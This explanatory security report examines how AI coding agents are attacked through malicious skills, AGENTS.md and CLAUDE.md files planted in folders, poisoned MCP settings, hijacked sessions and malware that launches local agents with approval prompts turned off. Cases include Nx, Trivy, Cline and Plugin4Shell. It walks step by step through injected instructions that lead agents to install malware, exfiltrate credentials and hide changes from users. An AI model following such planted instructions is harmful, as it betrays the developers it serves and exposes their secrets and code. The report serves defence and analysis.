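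Invented names can also spread through skills. Two skills written with AI, both in a public collection, told agents to use npx to run a nonexistent package, react-codeshift. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the name on npm and saw downloads immediately. A better model would not necessarily avoid this error, because the agent takes the name from instructions the user installed instead of inventing it.

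### Skills that steer the choice

A skill's author can also influence the agent's choice on purpose. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes a demonstration by the security company's researchers with Claude Code:

1. A developer adds an unofficial marketplace and enables a harmless-looking plugin that contains a skill for managing dependencies.
2. Later, the developer asks the agent to install a common Python library.
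3. The skill directs the agent to fetch the library from a source that the attacker controls.
4. The agent installs an altered copy, which works normally and also contains the attacker's code.

Here the developer asked for the right package by its correct name, so checking the name would not help. The developer would have to notice where the agent was downloading it from.

The skill can be free of malware, since the malicious code is in a library that the agent downloads later. A scanner that examines only the skill's files would need to recognise the download source as suspicious. But some companies legitimately redirect installations to their own servers, where they keep approved copies of libraries. As with the backup instruction in *Skill-Inject*, the text alone may not show whether the destination is the right one.

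SentinelOne compares the effect to compromising the package manager, because the skill remains available in later sessions. This slightly overstates the effect, since a compromised package manager would affect every installation on the machine, while the skill works only when the agent loads and follows it. A developer who typed the install command by hand would get the genuine library.

Tencent uses much the same technique for defence. Its free plugin Atuin, which Chen's article promotes, intercepts the agent's installations. It can replace an invented name with a real one, or a vulnerable version with a patched one, without telling the user. These replacements may well prevent mistakes, but they also let the plugin's operator decide what ends up in the project.

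An agent can choose outdated versions even when nobody is steering it. In Chen's tests of Python web projects, the model almost always chose versions from 2023 or earlier. One finished website included an old component with a known flaw that could let an attacker read the database. Such mistakes mainly endanger the software being developed and its users, rather than the developer's workstation.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

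Before it starts work, Codex reads AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions such as which tools to use and how to run the tests. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that since September 2026, Claude Code has also read this file in folders without a CLAUDE.md, its own version of the file. In a project folder, the developer or a colleague has normally written these instructions.

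In October 2026 Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its software had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package, before any code ran. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was running. The company couldn't determine how the file had got there.

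The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it described the installation as tool setup to complete before the user's task, according to VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Yang and colleagues used the same disguise in their experiment with skill files.

Forever Security then tested the attacker's file, unchanged, in an isolated virtual machine. The full sequence went like this:

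1. The user visits a web page that the researchers control.
2. The page saves the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder without asking.
3. The user starts Codex in that folder, and Codex reads the file.
4. Codex follows the instructions and adds an MCP server to its own settings.
5. The server's start command installs the malicious package through a separate system program, outside Codex's control.

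Codex therefore installed an add-on as well as a package, and the user had asked for neither. The new entry also applied to later sessions in other folders.

David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. In most of them, the researchers replaced the malware with a harmless command that opened a calculator, and they ran the real package only once. The percentage therefore measures how often Codex carried out the instructions, not what the malware could do afterwards. That remains unclear because the file used a macOS program to start the installation, while the campaign behind function-color delivers malware for Windows.

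The company's researchers also tested Claude Code, writing their own CLAUDE.md to try to redirect the agent's traffic to their server. About half of the attempts leaked a login token. Forever Security found Claude harder to fool than Codex, but the comparison isn't fair because the two attacks used different files and had different goals.

### How exposed developers are to this attack

Forever Security's claim that nobody has to click anything or make a mistake is true of the download in some browsers, but the user still has to start an agent in the Downloads folder. One of the researchers told the news site BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded.

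David recounts that BleepingComputer also tried the demonstration page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked first. An attentive user could therefore notice an unexpected file, but probably not if an agent was operating the browser unattended.

The company says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. These customers are organisations, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all developers do it. VPNLab adds that the company recorded more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there, but it is hard to tell how common the habit is without the total number of sessions.

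### Whose problem the file is

The security firm Forever Security believes OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as its makers intended. This is the firm's opinion, not a reply from either vendor.

OpenAI did answer an earlier report about the same kind of file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a compromised library that detected Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md, with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary. According to a summary on the aggregator daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised dependency.

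That is a reasonable answer to NVIDIA, whose attacker was already running code on the machine and could have changed the program directly. It doesn't apply to the Downloads case, where the attacker started with only a text file. The operating system would never run that file as a program, so the attacker needed the agent to turn it into running code.

Forever Security also gives up on a fix too quickly. An agent's maker could make the program ask the user before following instruction files in a folder where browsers save downloads, or before the model adds a server to the agent's settings. Asking only once whether to trust the folder would protect less, because new files keep arriving in Downloads after the user answers.

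### A hijacked session at a software company

The installation in the Downloads case never finished on the customer's machine. A poisoned package did get through in an intrusion from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Google's incident-response business. The victim was an unnamed company that provides software over the internet. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) sets out the sequence:

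1. An attacker took over an active session of a coding assistant.
2. The assistant recommended software that the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation.
3. The attacker used the developer's session to install the poisoned package from PyPI. It contained an *infostealer*, malware that collects credentials.
4. The attacker also stole tokens that gave access to the company's GitHub account.
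5. The attacker released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread across about 100 internal repositories and stole secrets and the source code of the company's products.
6. The attacker poisoned a package that the company published under its own name. Another employee installed that version, which caused a second infection.

The public account doesn't include the date of the intrusion, how the attacker took over the session, who accepted the recommendation, or whether that person looked at the package first.

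These gaps limit what the case can prove about agents' choices. Trent concludes that control over the assistant's suggestions "was enough", but the attacker controlled the session itself and may have been able to run commands through it directly. If so, the recommendation could have served mainly to make the installation look normal. An attacker who had only planted text for the assistant to read would have depended much more on someone accepting the recommendation.

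The damage also depended on the company's access controls. One poisoned package reached a developer's machine, and the stolen tokens presumably gave access to many of the repositories that the worm later infected. The same could have happened if a developer had picked the package from a web search.

Mandiant recommends that companies check any package an AI suggests against a list of approved packages and a cryptographic checksum. An approved list could have stopped the first infection. It would probably have done little against the second, because a company is likely to approve packages that carry its own name. A checksum from an earlier, clean version would have exposed the change, provided the employee's project was pinned to that version.

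## When malware installs or directs an AI agent

In most of the attacks described so far, a harmful file or add-on reached an agent that the developer was already using. But an attacker who can run code on a machine may also install an agent there, as happened with a tampered release of Cline in February 2026. Malware can also start an agent that the developer had installed earlier and give it instructions, as the malware in the Nx packages did in August 2025.

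### Why security software may not notice

Security software looks for known malware and unusual behaviour. A genuine agent isn't malware, and it may carry its maker's valid digital signature. The signature doesn't show who started the program or what they asked it to do. Agents also normally read many files, run shell commands and contact online services.

| What security software can observe | Developer using the agent | Malware using the agent |
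|---|---|---|
| The program | The genuine agent | The same |
| Files it opens | Mostly the project, sometimes settings and keys | Often the whole home directory |
| Network traffic | The model's provider, GitHub and similar services | Often the same |
| Permission checks | On or off | Usually off |
| What started the agent | A terminal or an editor | An install script or an unrelated extension |

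The last row is probably the best clue. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for Pillar Security, Cohen (2026) lists among the signs of compromise an editor extension that starts agents when a project opens. But some legitimate extensions also start agents, including Anthropic's for Claude Code. Running agents without permission checks is also weak evidence, since many developers do it.

Defences against prompt injection are less useful when malware starts the agent. They look for instructions in outside text, such as web pages, but the malware gives its instructions as the user's request. The malware can also start the agent in a mode that shows no approval prompts. The model may still refuse the request.

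### How Cline came to install OpenClaw

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as a command-line program and an editor extension. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), someone used a stolen npm publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program at 3:26 am Pacific time on February 17, 2026. The only changes were a new version number and an install script that installed OpenClaw without the user's consent. Cline published a clean version about 8 hours later and revoked the token. The attacker didn't alter the editor extensions.

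*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity, reports roughly 4,000 downloads. LWN's headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), counts each download as a compromised machine, which probably overstates the number. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

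The attacker probably got the token through another AI agent. In December 2025, Cline had set up Claude Code to handle the issues that people post in its GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the agent could run shell commands. In general terms, the route to the token was:

1. An attacker put an instruction to the agent in the title of an issue.
2. The agent followed it and ran the attacker's code on the server that was processing the issue.
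3. This job couldn't publish releases, but it shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the job that built Cline's nightly test releases. The attacker's code planted files in the cache.
4. The nightly job loaded those files, which gave the attacker access to Cline's publishing tokens.

The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported this flaw to Cline on January 1. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes several more attempts to reach the company, which acted only after Khan published the details on February 9. Cline removed the issue-handling agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. The npm page it used to check its work showed no active tokens. On February 10 someone anonymously emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials, and Khan forwarded the information to Cline. The company replied that it had revoked all the old tokens,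 but six days later someone used the one it had missed.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) found an earlier source for the attacker's idea than Khan's article. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive and found that an unknown user had posted it on January 28, twelve days before the article. The user had apparently copied the technique from a public copy of Cline's repository, where Khan had been testing the flaw. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3.

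Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done but doesn't identify who stole the token. The link between that issue and the theft is therefore a strong inference, and nobody has published a record of every step.

### Whether the Cline release was harmless

Cline's post-mortem states that "No malicious code was delivered". OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and OSV's advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low.

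Likhith nevertheless considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install on someone's machine. It can run commands and read credentials, and its background service keeps running after a restart. Plate (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, points out in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the tampered release neither installed nor started that service, and compares the attack to a prank. An LWN reader added that OpenClaw does nothing until someone gives it access to a model. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it affects only versions older than the one the script installed.

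Plate is right about the direct harm, but Cline's statement is weak evidence of how serious the breach was, because the added script was itself unauthorised code running under the developer's account. The same script could have fetched an infostealer, and the damage stayed small because the attacker chose OpenClaw instead, not because a defence worked. The script also requested the newest version of OpenClaw, so anyone able to publish a release could have supplied code to these machines too.

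The attacker's motive is unknown. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration better than a malicious campaign, partly because the same GitHub account had just probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had opened to bug hunters. Even so, the attacker installed software on strangers' machines without their permission.

A more serious attacker might not gain much from installing OpenClaw, because ordinary remote-control malware would do the same job without a model. The attacker would have to connect OpenClaw to a model to make it useful, and the LWN reader noted that an account key left on the victim's machine could help investigators identify the account's owner. The main advantage would be that some developers install OpenClaw on purpose, so finding it on a laptop doesn't by itself indicate an attack.

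StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication because it lacked *provenance*, a cryptographic record that links a package to the source code and automated job that produced it. Earlier releases had this record, but Cline had left the older, token-based publishing method enabled.

### The Nx packages

The attack on the build tool Nx took place six months earlier. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account, Strumpflohner (2025) reports that attackers used a flaw in an automated GitHub job to steal the project's npm token, then used the token to publish malicious packages on August 26, 2025. The theft did not involve an AI agent. These packages also lacked provenance, which helped the maintainers recognise the attack, but npm still let people install them.

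The maintainers say the packages were available for 4 hours, while Kurmi (2025), writing for StepSecurity, says it was just over five. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, report that Nx normally gets 4.6 million downloads a week.

The malware ran as an install script and went through these steps:

1. Ordinary code collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm.
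2. The script checked whether the command-line agents Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q were on the machine.
3. It started any it found with their approval prompts turned off and asked them to list files that might hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets.
4. It uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft, and Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first. An agent can interpret a general description of what to look for, so the attacker doesn't have to write a search routine for every kind of file. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* adds that the approach may help malware avoid detection but is less reliable.

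Wiz used data from over a thousand victims to measure how the agents responded. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed, and some of those agents didn't run because of expired credit or faulty settings. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions. Gemini refused less often, but in almost a quarter of its interactions a default restriction kept it inside the project folder. In many other cases, the agents searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

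The AI search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets among the 20,000 files taken this way. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets, so the ordinary code took most of them. The attacker also rewrote the agents' instructions between releases, and the agents refused more often when one version presented the search as an authorised security test.

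Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the leaked data. Attackers used such tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands more valid credentials in those repositories.

### The altered Trivy extension

In late February 2026, an attacker went further and had local agents collect the secrets and send them out. Cohen traces the campaign to a GitHub account whose profile described it as an autonomous security research agent, but believes a person chose the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks.

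One target was Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities. A flaw in an automated job exposed a token that gave the attacker access to the project's publishing credentials. The attacker used those credentials to release two altered versions of Trivy's VS Code extension, 1.8.12 and 1.8.13, on Open VSX. Van der Zee and Burckhardt (2026) report in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX in Aqua Trivy* that the added code was not in the extension's public GitHub repository, so a developer who reviewed the source there would not have found it.

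When a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five agents in the background: Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro. It set each one to act without asking for approval and hid its output. The two versions then gave the agents different instructions:

| | Version 1.8.12 | Version 1.8.13 |
|---|---|---|
| How the task was presented | A compliance investigation, in about 2,000 words | A shorter request for a report |
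| What the agents were to collect | SSH keys, cloud credentials, API tokens and financial data | A list of installed tools and MCP servers, with login sessions and tokens |
| Where they were to send it | Every channel they could find, such as email and Slack | A new repository in the developer's own GitHub account |

The second version's uploads would have been harder to notice on the network because they would have looked like the developer's normal use of GitHub. *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms that the code in 1.8.12 was designed to use a local agent for theft. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) lists both versions as malicious and the earlier ones on Open VSX as clean.

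Nobody has published a count of victims. When Cohen wrote in early March, no public repositories had the name that version 1.8.13 told agents to use. Cohen suggests that either nobody installed that version or the data left through the channels in the earlier one. The agents may also have refused or failed, as many did in the Nx attack, or created private repositories that a public search wouldn't find.

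### Where an agent refused

The refusal within 82 seconds that Pillar Security reported was part of the same campaign, but it didn't happen on a developer's workstation. About ninety minutes after compromising Trivy, the attacker targeted another project, which used Claude Code to review proposed changes automatically. The attacker submitted a change that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions to vandalise the README and post a fake approval. Claude Code identified the attack and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions disguised as a consistency policy, and Claude Code detected those too.

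This is good evidence that an agent can recognise hostile instructions in a change it is reviewing, but weaker evidence that it would recognise those in the Trivy extension, which gave agents its instructions as if they came from the user. The Nx figures are closer to the Trivy case, though they come from the models of August 2025.

An AI agent can still decline a task when its approval prompts are turned off, although the user loses the chance to object. The Nx malware had turned off Claude's prompts, and Claude still refused almost a quarter of the time. Cohen therefore goes too far in also claiming that agents in permissive modes carry out a task without evaluating whether it is legitimately authorized.

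### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, said the attack might involve an engineer's compromised laptop. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the company's November 3 findings added a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool.

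In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says the attacker used the AI tool on October 20 to help reach two more engineers' computers. His account connects the tool to an attack on workstations but doesn't establish that the tool was a coding agent or that it ran on an engineer's machine. The Nx and Trivy cases are much clearer examples of attackers using a developer's own agent.

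Segal lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal says. More than a year before the theft, the Nx attack had raised the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools, though Segal calls the theft the first large incident to do so. The theft is by far the most expensive such incident.

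## Changes after installation

A review of an add-on covers only what the reviewer looked at, and the developer may later run something else. Someone who read the fake postmark-mcp package on the day it appeared could have approved it for good reasons and still lost email once the altered version came out. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describes the time of review and the time of use as two different moments. Four kinds of change can come between them or outlast the add-on:

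- The author releases an update.
- Somebody else gains control of the add-on's repository.
- The owner of a web page that the add-on tells the agent to read replaces the text.
- The add-on changes the agent's settings, and the changes stay after the developer removes it.

### Updates

Some add-ons, such as editor extensions and remote MCP servers, can change without any action by the developer. A local MCP server can also change this way if its settings entry names a package but no version, because the launcher may fetch a newer release than the one the developer reviewed.

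Skills often change only when the user updates them, but the user may have little control over what an update installs. The cloud security company Orca Security examined a prominent skill marketplace, which it doesn't name, and found that a single command updated every installed skill. Users couldn't update one skill alone, see what had changed or pin a version. The marketplace scanned a skill when it first listed it, and again only once the skill became popular. Between those scans, which could be days or weeks apart, the listing kept showing the first result.

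To test this, Orca submitted a harmless skill, waited for it to pass the scan, and then changed its instructions so that agents would run Orca's test code. Real users installed the changed version while the marketplace still displayed the clean result. The code sent back only each machine's network address and name. Orca logged the machines that ran the code, but its article gives no total.

On the same marketplace, installing a skill also silently replaced any installed skill with the same name, even one from a different source. Orca built a skill that had the agent install a second one, which overwrote a widely used skill from the marketplace's operator. A user who had reviewed the operator's skill would then have been running Orca's instead.

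### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Criminals have used delayed changes too. In August 2026 the agent security company Zenity presented a case from Skills.sh, the catalogue run by the cloud company Vercel. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, attackers copied real skills and published them under similar names. The copies stayed harmless while they gained users. The attackers then added instructions for the agent to collect and send out credentials and details of the machine. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* lists SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, package manager tokens and environment files among the targets.

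Anyone who read one of these skills before the change would have found nothing wrong with its instructions. Only the name and publisher were suspicious, and a user who had chosen the skill for its popularity had little reason to check either.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. This stopped new installations from those listings, but copies remained on users' machines and in other repositories. Each user has to learn that the copies are there and then delete them by hand.

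In its press release, Zenity (2026) describes a separate malicious skill that went undetected for several months. By then it was among the 150 most popular skills on one of the largest registries.

### When a repository changes hands

An update can also come from somebody the developer never chose to trust. A catalogue such as Skills.sh links to a repository, so whoever controls the repository decides what the next user receives. Control can pass to another person when the owner hands over the project, an attacker takes over the account, or the owner gives up an account name that a stranger can register. The link in the catalogue may look the same afterwards.

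AIR, the company that reported TrojanPony, calls such takeovers SkillJacking. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's article about a later finding, gives the SkillJacking results as 925 skills in use and 134,000 affected agents. AIR writes that the skills "were hijacked", but this could mean that its researchers took them over, found that others already had, or showed that a takeover was possible. A cautious reading is only that the 925 skills could be taken over.

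Holzbauer and colleagues found many dead listings, which suggests that catalogue operators don't keep close track of what they link to. However, a missing skill doesn't mean that a stranger can claim its repository.

An attacker with a stolen token can change a repository without becoming its owner. The TrojanPony attacker altered 20 repositories this way, including learning-cmake, which had about 3,300 stars, according to 自由時報's *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. People had starred the real developer's work, and the stars stayed on the page after the attacker added the malware.

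### A web page the agent reads later

A skill can become harmful even if nobody touches its files. AIR demonstrated this in an experiment that it published in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) gives the sequence:

1. AIR wrote a skill named brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google.
2. It submitted the skill to a marketplace repository that had about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under the repository's star count.
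3. For set-up instructions, the skill sent the agent to a web address that AIR controlled. At first this address led to Google's genuine documentation.
4. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. After many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script.
6. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

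Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that Skills.sh uses, had all rated the skill safe. They examined the skill's own files, which stayed harmless throughout. A scanner that also followed the link before step 5 would have found Google's documentation. To catch the change, somebody would have had to recheck the page each time an agent was about to read it.

Hoppe traced the proposed change, the maintainers' review and the skill file on GitHub, so AIR isn't the only source for how the skill got into the marketplace. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because those pages can change after a review.

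The ad was aimed at people who mostly don't write software, but the method would work equally well with a skill for programmers. Developers are used to skills that link to online documentation, such as set-up guides. Such a link adds another party to *P*, namely whoever controls the page, now or later. In its tests, Zenity also found skills running code from servers that no longer exist. If such a server's web address has lapsed, a stranger may be able to register it and respond to agents that still contact it.

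Zenity identified only dozens of dangerous skills, but more than 30% of them had Claude Code or OpenClaw download and run malware from an attacker's server. A reviewer who read every file in those skills would have seen an instruction to fetch something, but not the malware.

### What the large numbers count

These reports contain four large figures, which do not all measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it describes | What the company counted |
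|---|---|---|
| About 26,000 agents | AIR's test skill | Email addresses that the script sent back |
| 134,000 agents | The 925 skills in AIR's takeover study | AIR's summary doesn't explain |
| Over 1.7 million installs | One family of cloned skills on Skills.sh | All installs added together, not separate users |
| Over 250,000 installs | The skill that reached a registry's top 150 | Installs, which Zenity elsewhere calls machines |

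AIR's figure of 26,000 is the most informative of these because it counts addresses sent by a script that had run, rather than downloads. It may still overcount people, since someone who used the skill twice could have sent an address twice. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cautions that the number comes from AIR alone, and that the company was launching its own managed marketplace. AIR's later article claims that it "seized control" of these agents. A script could have been written to do that, but AIR's only collected email addresses.

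The 134,000 figure is harder to assess. If AIR derived it from install counts, it is much weaker evidence than the 26,000, although both are labelled "agents".

The count of 1.7 million installs doesn't show how many people lost credentials. One person may install several skills from the same family, or the same skill on several machines. The total may also include people who installed a copy while it was harmless, never updated it, and so never received the malicious instructions. TechRadar's headline presents the number as evidence of more victims than ever, which an install count can't support.

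Install counts can also be false. Orca found that anyone could raise a skill's count on the marketplace it studied without installing the skill, and its researchers added several thousand to the count of one of their own skills. This finding may not apply to Skills.sh, but attackers have a reason to inflate a clone's count to make it look trustworthy.

Install counts are easily presented as machine counts. Zenity's product page *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else* has a heading about a skill that reached 250,000 machines, but the text below it describes a skill installed more than 250,000 times.

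### Pinning

Pinning is the usual protection against unwanted updates and new owners. A plugin marketplace can pin a plugin to a *commit*, one snapshot of its repository, identified by a 40-character hash. The agent should then install only that snapshot, whatever the repository's owner publishes later.

A pin covers only the files in the snapshot. It would not have stopped AIR's June experiment, because the skill's files never changed. A pinned skill can also contain instructions to install packages without specifying a version, so those packages can change even if the skill doesn't.

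Pinning an add-on to one version also blocks security fixes, so somebody has to review each new version and update the pin. If that person approves updates without reading them, pinning only delays a malicious one. The delay can still help, since other people may discover the problem first.

### Plugin4Shell

A pin also depends on the agent checking that it received the pinned code. On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had all requested the pinned snapshot without checking what they received. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would install it as if it were the reviewed version.

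AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent could install the substituted code without any action by the user. An honest marketplace with careful reviewers would not have helped much, because the failure was in the agent. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, says the fix takes one line of code, which compares the code received with the pin and stops the installation if they differ.

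The vendors responded very differently. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on September 27 and published the results on October 6:

| Agent | Status | What the vendor made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on August 12 | A line in the list of changes |
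| GitHub Copilot | No fix found | No entry about checking the code received |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google moved consumer users to another program, Antigravity CLI, in June |

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on June 17, three months before publication, so Claude Code users who kept the program up to date were protected before the details came out. Copilot users were still unprotected when AIR published. GitHub's documentation still described a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in the repository, although AIR had shown that it was not.

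Google told AIR on August 4 that it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. Anyone who keeps using plugins in Gemini CLI therefore can't rely on a pinned version to stay unchanged.

As of September 18, none of the vendors had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number. Many companies decide which updates are urgent by reading release notes and CVE records. They would have found nothing about the Claude Code fix in either, even though it had been available since June.

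The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline are installations with the flaw, not successful attacks. To exploit the flaw, an attacker first needed control of a repository behind a plugin that the victim had installed or was about to install. The flaw made little difference to people who had not pinned their plugins, since the repository's owner could already send them new code. It mattered most to companies that had reviewed a version and pinned it. AIR sells a marketplace to such companies and states in the same article that its customers were not affected.

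### Settings that outlive the add-on

Uninstalling an add-on normally deletes its files, but not everything it wrote elsewhere on the machine, such as the SSH key and scripts from the altered Claude Code extension. Malware can also leave changes in the agent's settings, which the agent acts on in every new session.

A group of npm packages from February 2026, known as SANDWORM_MODE, did this. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for Endor Labs, lists 19 of them. Many had names close to those of popular packages, such as "claud-code" and "suport-color". After stealing credentials directly, the malware made three kinds of change to a developer's machine:

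1. It saved an MCP server in a folder of its own, outside the package.
2. It looked for the settings files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf, and added the server to each one that it found.
3. It added *git hooks*, commands that git runs at set moments, such as when a developer saves a change to a project's history. They work separately from an agent's hooks, and git runs them whether or not an agent is in use.

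The malware put the git hooks in a template folder, and git then copied them into every repository the developer created or downloaded. When the developer saved or uploaded a change, the hooks checked whether the project still depended on the malicious package and, if not, added it back. They also sent any npm tokens they found to the attacker.

Suppose a developer discovers the package and uninstalls it. The result would be:

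| What stays on the machine | What happens next | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The MCP server and its settings entries | The agent can start the server in the next session | Delete the entries from every agent's settings, and the server's folder |
| The git hook templates | New repositories receive the hooks | Delete the templates |
| Hooks that git has already copied | They can add the package back and send out npm tokens | Check each repository created or downloaded since the infection |
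| Credentials that the attacker has copied | They work until somebody revokes them | Replace them |

npm has removed all the known packages, so an attempt to reinstall one of them should now fail. That doesn't remove the hooks or the MCP server from a machine that already has them.

The MCP server's tool descriptions contained instructions for the agent to read SSH keys, cloud credentials and .env files, pass them to the server and not mention this to the user. Every tool the server offered carried these instructions, and the developer would normally never see them. Raj found that the server saved what it received in a local file, but found no code that sent the file anywhere. Raj's introduction describes the agent as exfiltrating secrets, which goes further than the analysis supports. The feature may have been unfinished, or the attacker may have planned to collect the file later. Other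 parts of the malware did send credentials out, so affected developers still had to replace their credentials.

An agent's hooks could give an attacker the same kind of foothold. Uninstalling a plugin should remove its hooks, but a hook that malware writes into the user's own settings file stays because it isn't tied to any plugin.

Memory and instruction files are a third hiding place. Agents read them at the start of a session to learn a user's preferences or a project's rules, and a skill can have the agent add a line to one. One skill in Zenity's study had the agent edit its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives in each session, so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another uninstalled Claude's own skill-creator and took its place without telling the user, so removing the replacement would not restore the original.

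SkillSafe's *ClawHavoc* claims that some skills in the ClawHavoc campaign planted instructions in SOUL.md, a file that defines an agent's persona, and that these remained after the user uninstalled the skill. It adds that copying the persona to a new project also copied the instructions. The article is unsigned and appears on a product's website, so it is weak evidence about the campaign itself, but Zenity's example works in much the same way.

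A planted line in a memory file is harder to find than an unknown MCP server because it is ordinary text like the rest of the file, much of which the agent may have written itself. A developer who has kept an earlier copy can compare the two versions. Asking the affected agent to clean up is risky because it would read the planted instructions and could start the malicious server before the cleanup began.

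## How many marketplace skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of malicious skills range from less than 0.2% to about 12%, and some widely quoted figures are higher because they measure something other than malice. Most audits that tried to confirm malice in large catalogues found that 0.1% to 0.4% of skills were malicious. Early audits of ClawHub found a much higher share.

### The main audits

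Most of the figures come from five audits. Liu, Wang and colleagues searched two marketplaces for security weaknesses. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author and appeared at USENIX Security, searched the same marketplaces for deliberate attacks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) audited ClawHub for Snyk. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran its own detector on seven registries. The fifth audit, by the security company ESET (2026), reported the largest count.

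| Audit | Skills and date | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Code rules and language-model classifiers | Any of 14 patterns that could be malicious, careless or just risky | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same marketplaces, January 2026 | Pattern search, detonation of 4,287 suspects, review by two people | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent | 157 (0.16%) |
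| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3,984 that ClawHub had hosted at any time up to February 3, 2026 | Rules and language models, then manual review of some flagged skills | Critical issues, and malicious skills confirmed by hand | 534 with a critical issue (13.4%), 76 confirmed (1.9%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven registries, published March 2026 | Automated detector, then manual review of the 620 skills it flagged | Skills that reviewers judged malicious | 400 (0.27%) |
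| ESET | About 900,000 from popular repositories, March to May 2026 | The company's own scanning systems | Skills that it blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 (about 0.33%) |

### Weakness and intent

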